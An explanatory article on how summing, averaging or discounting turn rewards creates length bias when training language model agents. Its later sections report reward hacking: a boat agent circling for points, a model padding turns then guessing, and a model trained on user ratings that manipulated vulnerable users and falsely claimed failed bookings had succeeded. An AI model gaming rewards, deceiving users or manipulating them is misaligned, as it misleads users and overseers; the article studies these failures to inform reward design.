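# Summing, averaging and discounting turn rewards: length bias in reinforcement learning for language model agents

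## Episodes, turn rewards and the ways of combining them

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. A language model agent is a language model that acts in rounds, called turns. Each turn consists of an action, such as a message to a user, a search query or a move in a game, and the reply, which the agent reads before it acts again. An episode is the whole interaction, from the first turn to the last. Many papers call an episode a trajectory or rollout.

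A language model agent often receives a turn reward at every turn, while common training methods need a single episode score for the whole episode. The aggregation rule is the formula that computes this score from the turn rewards. The choice of rule matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because the agent may then raise its score by prolonging the interaction or ending it early. Length bias is a pressure towards longer or shorter episodes or outputs that does not come from the quality of the result.

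The question of how to combine rewards is older than language models. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent maximizes the return, which can be any specified function of the reward sequence; the simplest is the plain sum. The chapter also treats the time at which an episode ends as a random variable that normally differs between episodes.

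### A conversation and a game

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight training environments for agents that assist users. In one, IntentionGym, a simulated user posts a vague request, for example about travel, and the agent has to ask questions until it has uncovered every missing detail. A language model checks which details each question addresses. The agent earns 1.0 for a detail of high importance, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low. A question that covers several details loses 0.2 for each detail after the first.

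Suppose a request lacks one detail of each grade, and the agent uncovers them in three separate questions. The turn rewards are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2.1 and average 0.7. If the agent also asks one irrelevant question, that turn has a reward of 0, so the sum stays at 2.1 but the average drops to 0.525.

The game is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure and Credit Assignment*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a six-by-six board with one box. The agent has at most three turns, with up to three moves in each. Solving the puzzle earns 10, pushing a box onto its target earns 1, and a reply in the required format earns 0.5. Each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved subtracts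 0.1. Three moves lose at most 0.3, so a well-formatted turn that achieves nothing on the board still earns at least 0.2.

### Five aggregation rules

Let an episode have n turns with turn rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Five rules cover most of what researchers use.

| Aggregation rule | Episode score |
|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n |
| Discounted sum | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ |
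| Sum less a per-turn cost | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) − cn |
| Final outcome alone | z, one judgement of the end result |

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay, and c is a fixed penalty for each turn.

Qian and colleagues tried both the sum and the discounted sum. Each of their turn rewards measures an incremental gain, so the sum recovers the total progress, while the discounted sum gives a higher score to an agent that makes the same progress earlier. Wei and colleagues write the discounted sum with γ already applied to the first reward, which multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged. *ProCredit* (2026) derives that inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of earlier turns by 5% of the discounted value of the rewards still to come when γ is 0.95, and does not lower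 it when γ is 1.

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages the turn rewards. A judge model scores each turn of a conversation against its own checklist, whose item weights add up to 1. Dividing the total score by the number of turns keeps the result between 0 and 1, however long the conversation is.

The textbook example of a per-turn penalty is a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every time step before it escapes. Qian and colleagues' environments have a setting for such a penalty, but they left it at zero in their training runs.

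Sutton and Barto's textbook uses chess as its example of rewarding only the final outcome. The agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They warn against rewarding subgoals such as capturing pieces, since the agent might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives search and tool-using agents a single reward when the interaction ends. The rules also overlap in practice. For example, Wei and colleagues count the outcome reward as the reward of the last turn, so a sum over all turns includes it.

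### One sequence of rewards, six stopping points

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. An agent can earn 0.9 in its first turn, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and it may stop after any of the six turns. The agent might be an assistant that asks its most useful question first and gains less from each later one.

| Stop after turn | Reward of that turn | Sum | Mean | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | Sum less 0.5 a turn |
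|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.11 | **0.8** |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 2.40 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 2.59 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | **3.2** | 0.53 | **2.71** | 0.2 |

The sum is highest after turn 6, at 3.2, because every turn adds a positive reward. The mean is highest after turn 1, at 0.9, because every later reward is below the average so far. Subtracting 0.5 per turn makes the total highest after turn 3, at 0.8, because that is the last turn with a reward above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum is still highest after turn 6, because discounting shrinks the later rewards but keeps them positive.

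The final outcome alone has no column because it depends on a separate judgement of where the interaction ended up, not on the six turn rewards. If that judgement is the same at every stopping point, all six scores are equal and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer one length to another.

The best stopping point for the user depends on how much they value their time. If they place no value on it, the last 0.2 of reward is worth having. If the time each turn takes is worth 0.5 of reward to them, stopping after three turns is best. Stopping after turn 1 gives up 2.3 of the available 3.2, and is best only if the time each turn takes is worth at least 0.8.

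### Who ends an episode

All of this assumes that the agent can decide when to stop, which it often can. For example, an agent that answers questions with a search engine chooses at each turn between making another query and giving a final answer, which ends the episode.

The user can also end an episode, by leaving or by being satisfied. In PersuadeGym, another of Qian and colleagues' environments, the agent argues against a claim that the simulated user holds, and the episode ends once the user strongly disagrees with the claim. In other cases the environment applies its own rule. IntentionGym ends the episode when no missing detail remains. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the environment sends the next user message only if the agent has passed every checklist item that the rest of the conversation depends on, and otherwise ends the episode. Finally, an episode can end because it reaches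 the turn cap, the maximum number of turns. Qian and colleagues set the cap to 16 in training, and Wei and colleagues set it to three in Sokoban and four in their main search experiments.

An agent can therefore affect the length of an episode without an explicit "stop" action. In IntentionGym, it can prolong the episode by delaying the question about the last missing detail, and under the checklist rule, a poor answer ends the conversation early. The turn cap limits how much an agent can gain by prolonging an episode, but episode lengths can still vary below the cap.

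The choice between sum and mean stops mattering only when every episode has the same number of turns, n. The mean is then the sum divided by the same n for every episode, so the episode with the larger sum also has the larger mean. A penalty of c per turn subtracts cn from every episode, so it doesn't change the ranking either. Discounting can still change the ranking, because it depends on when rewards arrive. Suppose one two-turn episode has rewards 1 and 0, and another has 0 and 1.05. The second has the larger sum, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted sum is 0.945, which is less than the first episode's 1.

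Some experiments use episodes of fixed length. In one of theirs, Wei and colleagues had the agent always search in the first turn and answer in the second. They describe the fixed number of turns as a limitation of the method they tested there, since one question may need a single search and another several.

Sutton and Barto's chapter makes the same point through an exercise on whether adding a constant to every reward would alter an episodic task such as running a maze. It would if the episode length can vary. Adding a constant k to each of n turn rewards raises their sum by kn, which is more for a longer episode, but raises their mean by k whatever the length. A per-turn penalty is the case in which k is negative. The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters when rewards are summed. A judge that grades turns from 0 to 1 induces different behaviour from one that grades the same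 turns from −0.5 to 0.5, even if they agree on which turns are better.

### From the score to the training update

The episode score affects the agent only through the training update. Most of the methods discussed here are policy-gradient methods, where the policy is the model's rule for choosing its next output given what has happened so far. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

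1. The current model attempts the same task several times. Its outputs are partly random, so the episodes differ.
2. The aggregation rule gives each episode a score.
3. GRPO compares each score with the others in the group and computes an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than the group's average the episode did.
4. The update changes the model's parameters so that the outputs in episodes with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in episodes with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update keeps the change small.

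For a group of G episodes with scores S₁, …, S_G, the advantage of episode i is

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the scores in the group and s their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Qian and colleagues compute s by averaging the squared deviations over the group and taking the root, and add a tiny constant to the denominator.

Suppose the agent in the six-reward example attempts its task four times and stops after turns 1, 2, 3 and 6. The rewards in these episodes sum to 0.9, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.2. The sums have a mean of 2.025 and a standard deviation of 0.841, so the first episode has an advantage of (0.9 − 2.025) / 0.841 = −1.34. The table gives the advantages of the other three episodes, and of all four under two other rules.

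| Stops after turn | Sum | Advantage | Mean | Advantage | Sum less 0.5 a turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.34 | 0.90 | +0.98 | 0.4 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.39 | 0.85 | +0.62 | 0.7 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 2.3 | +0.33 | 0.77 | +0.03 | 0.8 | +1.15 |
| 6 | 3.2 | +1.40 | 0.53 | −1.63 | 0.2 | −1.36 |

The agent behaved the same way in all three cases, but the six-turn episode becomes more likely under the sum and less likely under the other two rules. Real groups are more complicated because sampled episodes differ in both what the agent did and when it stopped.

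Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. The four sums span 2.3 and the four means only 0.37, but the advantages are of similar size. If nothing but length separates the episodes, a small difference in score can therefore drive as strong an update as a large one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a handbook on training language models, notes that the division tends to give more weight to groups with little variation. It also describes a proposal to drop the division, which would give less weight to hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right. When all episodes have the same length n, the sum and the mean produce exactly the same advantages, because dividing all scores by n divides both Sᵢ − m and s by n.

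When all scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when attempts are scored only on the final outcome and all of them succeed, even if one took three turns and another took ten.

Wei and colleagues point out that standard GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole episode. If a six-turn episode scores above its group's average, the update reinforces everything the agent wrote in it equally, including the useful first question and the decision to continue after the fifth turn.

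### Turns and tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one turn may contain a handful or several thousand. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ren and colleagues derive from this that a turn's gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters to make the turn more likely, is the sum of its tokens' gradients. An episode's length can therefore mean its number of turns or its number of tokens, and one can rise while the other falls. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with several variants of another training method on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of search questions. One variant averaged more turns than reinforcement learning (5.66 against 5.41) but used fewer tokens on easy tasks (2,715 against 3,532) and slightly more on hard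 tasks (4,140 against 4,065).

The effect of a length penalty depends on whether it applies per turn or per token. An agent penalized per turn can reduce the penalty by packing three questions into one long message, which IntentionGym discourages with a deduction of 0.2. The difference is larger with discounting. A factor of 0.99 per turn leaves 99% of a reward that arrives one turn later, while the same factor per token leaves about 5% after a turn of 300 tokens. Ren and colleagues use a similar decay when they pass credit back from the end of an episode, and they apply it once per turn so that long messages do not weaken the credit.

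Papers define "turn" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include many tool calls, which they call steps. When they divide by the number of turns, extra tool calls therefore do not increase the divisor, whereas they would if each call and its result counted as a turn. Many training objectives also average over an episode's tokens after the advantages are computed, which can introduce a separate length bias regardless of how the turn rewards are combined.

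## Adding up the rewards of every turn

The standard objective in reinforcement learning is the sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) defines an agent's purpose as maximizing cumulative discounted reward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calls the sum the canonical form but argues against it.

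One reason for its popularity is that an agent can compute it backwards, turn by turn. Let Gₜ be the sum of the rewards from turn t to the end of the episode. Then

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁,

and G is zero after the last turn. In the travel conversation with turn rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the third question has G = 0.4, the second 1.1 and the first 2.1. Each turn gets credit for what came after it and none for what came before. The same recursion finds the best plan: start from the last possible turn, work out the best action there, and step back one turn at a time. Rewards already earned never enter the calculation, so an agent with 5 points and an agent with none face the same choice if their situations are otherwise the same. An average doesn't have this property, because the effect of one more turn on an average depends on the rewards so far.

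Summing is most justified when each reward is an increment of progress. If Pₜ measures progress after turn t and rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, the intermediate values cancel and the rewards add up to Pₙ − P₀, the total progress made. This is why an irrelevant question left the sum for the travel conversation unchanged. A reward for what a user has newly learned works the same way. The intermediate values cancel only if the agent loses reward when it loses progress. Otherwise, the agent can undo its work and collect the reward for redoing it.

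### When an agent should stop

Suppose the agent has finished turn t with a running total of Sₜ. If it stops, its episode score is Sₜ. If it continues and acts as well as it can from then on, its expected score is Sₜ + E[F], where F is the sum of all later rewards and E[F] is its expected value. Since Sₜ appears in both, it cancels, and the agent gains by continuing whenever

E[F] > 0.

The next reward alone isn't enough to choose the best action. For example, a search agent's next query might give a reward of −0.1 and have a 50% chance of finding a page that earns 1 on the following turn. The next reward is negative, but the expected sum of future rewards is −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent should search.

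If no turn reward is negative, continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. Every extra turn raises the total, up to the turn cap, if all turn rewards are positive. This is not a problem if each reward measures the full benefit of the turn minus the value of the user's time.

A large reward for finishing does not by itself prevent delay, because under an undiscounted sum the agent collects the same reward whenever it finishes. In Wei and colleagues' Sokoban, a wasted but well-formatted turn earns at least 0.2. An agent that could solve the puzzle at once would therefore gain at least 0.4 by wasting two turns and solving it on the third, provided that the wasted moves leave the puzzle as easy as before. The 11 points for solving the puzzle and placing the box discourage this only if delaying puts them at risk. If the two wasted turns earn 0.4 in total, delaying no longer raises the expected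 reward once it carries a risk of about 4% of failing to solve the puzzle before the cap.

### The zero point of the scale

Because a constant k added to every turn reward counts once for each turn in the sum, it changes the stopping rule to

E[F] + k·E[N] > 0,

where N is the number of further turns. The agent should continue while the future rewards, measured on the original scale, are worth more than −k for each expected turn. A constant that leaves the ranking of individual turns untouched therefore decides how good a turn has to be to be worth having.

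Suppose a user rates their satisfaction with every turn from 1 to 5. The designer can sum the raw ratings, subtract 3 from each first so that the middle of the scale counts as zero, or subtract 5 from each so that a perfect turn counts as zero and any other turn counts as negative. The table shows all three totals for each of five invented conversations.

| Conversation | Ratings | Raw sum | Centred on 3 | Less 5 a turn |
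|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, solved in two turns | 5, 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, then six turns of small talk | 5, 5, then 4 six times | 34 | 10 | −6 |
| Easy problem, dragged out over eight turns | 2 eight times | 16 | −8 | −24 |
| Hard problem, solved on the fifth turn | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 13 | −2 | −12 |
| Hard problem, abandoned after one turn | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

With raw ratings, eight poor turns score higher than two perfect ones, 16 to 10. Even the worst possible turn adds 1, so an agent always gains by keeping the user talking. Centring the ratings on 3 corrects that comparison, but solving the hard problem now scores −2 and abandoning it −1, because four frustrating turns outweigh one excellent one. Small talk rated 4 still adds 1 per turn for as long as the user will put up with it. Subtracting 5 instead removes the reward for small talk but increases the advantage of giving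 up on the hard problem.

The zero point still matters under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels a constant added to every *episode*, but a constant added to every *turn* changes the scores of long episodes more than those of short ones. In a group of the two-turn solution and the eight-turn one, the short episode has an advantage of −1 with raw ratings and +1 with centred ratings.

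A defender of the sum can reply that the problem is with the ratings. Under a sum, a reward of zero means that the turn was worth as much as no turn at all. Points, money and solved subtasks often have such a zero, but a rating scale does not, because the user was asked how good the turn was, not whether they would rather have skipped it. This reply is correct, but the designer still has to find the right zero, which may differ between users and between problems.

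### Survival and termination bias

Well before anyone trained language model agents this way, researchers in robotics and simulated control encountered the zero-point problem in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, an agent learns to copy an expert without seeing any reward from the task. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action in a given situation came from the expert. The more the agent's actions resemble the expert's, the more reward it receives.

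Two formulas for that reward were in common use: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, so both give higher rewards to more expert-like actions, but they create opposite incentives about episode length. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, describe the two effects. Survival bias is the tendency of an agent with positive rewards to avoid finishing the task so that it can keep collecting them. Termination bias is the tendency of an agent with negative rewards to end the episode as quickly as possible, whether or not that completes the task. Both arise because ending the episode implicitly gives a reward of zero from then on, which is worse than continued positive rewards and better than continued negative ones.

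Their derivation for survival bias assumes a perfect discriminator that pays R for an expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also make a wrong move, correct it, make another wrong move, and so on, earning 0, R, 0, R without end. With a discount factor of γ, the loop is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

The loop is worth at least as much as finishing, R, when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for every discount factor from about 0.618 upwards. At a typical 0.99, it is worth almost 50 times as much. Even with a discriminator that never makes a mistake, the agent would therefore learn not to copy the expert's last step.

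Jena and colleagues proposed a "neutral" reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D). In the same idealized setting, it gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. The loop now starts with a reward of −R, and its value is −R / (1 + γ), which is below R for any discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong move also gives −R instead of R.

They tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty the agent only has to reach a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. Episodes in these two end only when the agent succeeds or time runs out. In the other three, a mistake can also end the episode. GoToDoor has four coloured doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts as success only if it opened the red one first. DistShift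 ends when the agent touches either the goal or lava. The agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table shows the success rate over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
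| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The constant rewards contain no information about the expert, yet a constant of −0.69 per step taught the agent to reach the goal in Empty every time, because reaching it ended the penalties. In GoToDoor, the same constant taught the agent to go to the nearest door, whatever its colour. With always-positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in all five environments.

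The row for a learned end-state reward is Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an earlier remedy by Kostrikov and colleagues that estimates the value of having finished. It doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones, and Jena and colleagues give this as the reason for its result of 0.26 in GoToDoor.

The evidence for survival bias is very strong here, with success rates near 0 against rates near 1, but the evidence for termination bias under a trained discriminator is weaker. Each success rate comes from 60 test episodes, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 in GoToDoor is only about two episodes, although the difference in DistShift is about seven.

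Wang and Li then found almost the reverse pattern. They compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, and normalized the results so that a score near 1 means successful imitation. The always-positive reward scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all six tasks. The always-negative reward scored 1.10 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Reacher, but between −0.01 and 0.02 on the other four. The neutral reward did well on the same two tasks, reached 0.32 on a third and scored about zero on the rest. They suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had imagined, and that the opposite bias is much more common.

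The two sets of results differ because of what ends an episode. In the four tasks where the negative reward failed, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so staying upright is most of the task and a survival bias helps. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, nothing the robot does ends the episode early, so all episodes have the same length and, as expected, the sign of the reward made little difference. The bias therefore depends on the combination of the reward's zero point and the events that end an episode.

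Another of Wang and Li's formulas, like a 1-to-5 rating, gives even the least expert-like action a reward of 1. Its maximum is 2.72 per step. It scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant, whereas formulas that rank actions in the same order but have a minimum of 0 scored about 1 on all three. Wang and Li suspect that the formula damaged early learning by giving at least 1 for behaviour that looked nothing like the expert's.

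### The boat race

The best-known case of an agent that kept collecting rewards instead of finishing comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect that aim.

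The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI says no boat could reach that score by completing the course normally.

Because the targets reappear, the sum of rewards no longer equals total progress. Hitting a target for the tenth time earns as much as the first hit but brings the boat no nearer the finish. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way intended to make a task easier to learn, and concludes that this one changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. The stopping rule predicts the circling, because crossing the finishing line would have ended a stream of positive rewards.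 OpenAI's account doesn't give the length of the runs, so it is unclear how much of the 20% came from playing for longer and how much from hitting targets faster.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, still uses the boat race as its classic example of reward hacking, or earning high reward without achieving the intended goal. No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a language model agent that learned to prolong a game to collect more step rewards. The closest case is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which converts a set of small safety tests into text. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track and earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. In one episode, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off from about step 36, even though it noted in its written reasoning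 that it had been oscillating.

The loop did not prolong the episode, which had a limit of 50 steps. The model had also received no training on the game, so its behaviour cannot show how training on a summed reward affects a model. GPT-5-mini averaged a lower observed reward with its loop (9.43) than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did by driving proper laps (24.07). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also studies reward hacking by language models in text games, but the exploits it plants are a hidden solution, a logical bug and opportunities to read or edit the prompt, none of which involves keeping a game going.

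### A bonus for every turn

A more direct test of summed turn rewards comes from He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, who trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. At each turn it can request more frames from part of the video, ask which frame corresponds to a given time, or give its final answer. A correct answer earns 1. To find out whether they should encourage more turns, He and colleagues added a bonus of

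0.2 × (T − 1), up to a maximum of 0.6,

where T is the number of turns and the final answer doesn't count towards the bonus. The maximum is therefore reached with three turns of analysis and a fourth for the answer.

In one version, the model received the bonus whether or not its answer was correct. The average number of turns rose to a peak of more than three, then fell abruptly around training step 270, along with the length of the responses. He and colleagues print an example from the collapsed model in which the written reasoning only repeats the action, and the model then guesses an answer on the next turn. In another version, only correct answers earned the bonus, and the number of turns again rose and then fell, this time around step 170. In discussing these runs, He and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but they describe the collapsed model as failing the task completely. They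 dropped the bonus from their final design.

They blame the inherent instability of training over many turns, and a bonus that steered the model towards producing just enough valid text to reach another turn instead of reasoning about the video. The arithmetic supports the second explanation, at least for the unconditional bonus. On a question with six options, like most of those they print, a random guess after three empty turns earns an average of about 0.17 for the answer plus 0.6 in bonuses, or 0.77. A model that answers immediately and is right 56% of the time averages only 0.56. Their system reached that accuracy on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of video questions, after reinforcement learning on that benchmark alone.

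The bonus doesn't explain why the number of turns then fell. With six options, a random guess after one empty turn earns 0.17 + 0.2 = 0.37, about half of what the model could get by guessing after three empty turns. A reward-maximizing agent would have stayed at the cap. The stopping rule predicts the rise in turns, but the fall looks like a failure of the training process, which the bonus may have made more likely. The collapse in the conditional version also suggests a training failure, since empty turns followed by a guess earn much less there than careful work.

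Two other experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that adding up turn rewards is not the only cause of such problems. In the first, they gave the model a flat bonus of 0.2 for asking about a frame number at least once, whatever its final answer. The model learned to ask for the same frame number three times in a row, although only the first request earned the bonus. In the second, they rewarded correct formatting, and the model soon stopped taking actions and answered straight away. A malformed action ends the episode with no reward, so each extra turn put the formatting reward at risk. The resulting pressure towards short episodes resembles termination bias, even though no reward was negative.

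In work on mathematical reasoning, Cheng and colleagues report a different problem with summing rewards. Their model writes a solution in steps within a single answer, and a second model scores each step. They argue that summing these scores lets an answer's value grow with its number of steps, which encourages the model to exploit the scoring. They instead credit each step with the lowest score from that step onward, and give no credit to steps after the worst one. The range of possible values then doesn't depend on the number of steps.

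Training with the sum of the step scores collapsed almost from the start. With the minimum score, models reached results comparable to training on checked final answers in 30% as many training steps. In a worked example, the scorer gave high marks to three opening steps of general thinking and low marks to several incorrect steps of the solution, and the sum made the opening steps more likely. The model learned to think aloud and never solve the problem, rather than to write endless answers. This is a bias towards types of step that score well. Cheng and colleagues also saw their models exploit the scorer with answers of a single step or none. The experiment is good evidence against summing the scores of an unreliable scorer, but only indirect evidence that a sum makes episodes longer.

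### Simulated users who rate each reply

Summing rewards ought to cause trouble when a user gives every reply a positive rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model in such conversations. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, so every turn had a positive reward. Training reinforced the replies in the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged those in the lowest-scoring sixteenth.

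The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed the encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of simulated users in a therapy-like setting responded well to harmful advice, the model learned to target them.

One of the paper's appendices states that a conversation's score is the sum of the ratings at each step, but another states that conversations of several turns received the average. The choice matters because another model sometimes let the simulated user leave early, so conversations could differ in length. A conversation with ratings of 8 and 5 scores higher than one that ends after a single 8 if the ratings are summed (13 to 8), but lower if they are averaged (6.5 to 8).

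Neither version could reveal an agent that prolongs conversations. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn. The booking and advice conversations lasted at most two, so an agent could gain only one extra turn, and the simulated user decided whether to leave. An agent might still have learned to keep the user from leaving, but the experiments measured lies, manipulation and harmful choices, not length. After a failed booking, the model sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details, which looks like stalling. But the simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted an error, which explains this behaviour without any incentive to add turns.

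Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where a sum of ratings could have made a larger difference. Training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond the level with one or two turns. They concluded that their method did not optimize well enough for longer conversations.

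## Averaging the rewards over the turns

Dividing the sum by the number of turns removes the zero-point problem. Adding a constant to every turn reward then raises every episode's mean by the same amount, so GRPO's advantages don't change.

Averaging correctly ranks the previous section's five rated conversations within each problem, which none of the three sums did. The easy problem solved in two turns averages 5, adding six turns of small talk lowers that to 4.25, and dragging the problem out over eight poor turns averages 2. Solving the hard problem on the fifth turn averages 2.6, compared with 2 for abandoning it after one turn.

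Averaging also removes the incentive to pad an episode with extra turns. If an agent with an average rating of 4 adds ten more turns rated 4, its average stays at 4, whereas its raw sum rises by 40. Since the mean always lies between the lowest and highest turn reward, episodes of 3 turns and of 50 turns share one scale. This helps when a designer combines the turn rewards with something else, such as a judgement of the final result. A sum over 50 turns could outweigh that judgement, while a mean carries the same weight in every episode.

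### When more turns raise the average

Suppose the agent has finished turn t with a total of Sₜ, so that its mean so far is Mₜ = Sₜ / t. If it continues for N more turns and earns F in them, its mean becomes (Sₜ + F) / (t + N), which is a change of

(F − N·Mₜ) / (t + N).

This is positive exactly when F / N > Mₜ, so more turns help only if their mean reward exceeds the mean so far. If F and N are uncertain, the agent gains by continuing when the expected value of the whole expression is positive.

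A turn that earns less than the mean can still be worthwhile if the next turn earns enough. If an agent's mean reward is 0.5, a turn that earns 0 followed by one that earns 1.2 raises the mean, because the two average 0.6.

Another turn raises an agent's mean reward only if the turn's reward is above the agent's current mean. Suppose two agents could each take one more turn, worth 0.6 to the user. The agent with a mean of 0.3 takes it, and the agent with a mean of 0.9 stops, although the turn would help both users equally. This is why the mean in the six-reward example was highest after turn 1. In the travel conversation, an agent that could leave after uncovering the most important detail would average 1.0, compared with 0.7 for uncovering all three.

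After a bad opening, averaging encourages padding instead. Suppose the agent's first turn on the hard problem is rated 2, and the agent then gives up and makes small talk for six turns rated 4. Its average is 26 / 7 = 3.71, well above the 2.6 for solving the problem. Averaging discourages padding only when the added turns are rated no higher than the average so far.

Averaging most discourages useful turns that earn no reward themselves. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. An agent that answers at once and is right with probability p has an expected mean reward of p. If it first asks a clarifying question, which raises the probability to q, its expected mean reward is q / 2. Asking raises the expected mean only if q is more than twice p, so an agent that is already right more than half the time never gains by asking, even if the user's reply would make it certain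 to be right. With a sum, asking raises the expected reward whenever q is greater than p. With averaging, a search agent that is right 30% of the time without searching would need to be right more than 60% of the time after one search, or 90% after two, to gain from searching.

A designer can reward the question itself, as IntentionGym does. This works only if the reward is large enough. When rewards are averaged over the turns, a reward of 0.4 for a useful question still lowers an agent's average if that average is 0.7.

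### Why the past matters

When an agent maximizes the mean of its rewards instead of their sum, the best action depends on the rewards it has already collected. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general problem with a two-step task in which the agent maximizes the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is randomly 1 or −1, and the best second action depends on which it was. Earlier methods that ignored the reward history failed even on this task.

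Their remedy is to add the missing information to the agent's description of its situation. For a mean, two numbers are enough: the running total and the number of turns. The designer then replaces each turn reward by the change in the mean that it causes,

Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ = (rₜ − Mₜ₋₁) / t,

where M₀ = 0. These changes add up to the final mean, so any method built for sums can maximize it. In the six-reward example, the first three rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.9, −0.05 and about −0.083, which add up to 0.767. The conversion makes the stopping rule visible, since a turn has a positive converted reward only if it beats the average so far. The division by t also means that the same turn matters less the later it comes.

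*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes the mean reward of a finished sequence by working backward from the last reward, keeping a running sum and count, and dividing only at the end. Choosing the action that is best for the whole episode also requires the sum and count from the turns already taken.

GRPO avoids the backward calculation by scoring each episode after it has finished. This makes the agent's choice no easier, because a language model can count the turns in the conversation but usually has to guess the reward for each one.

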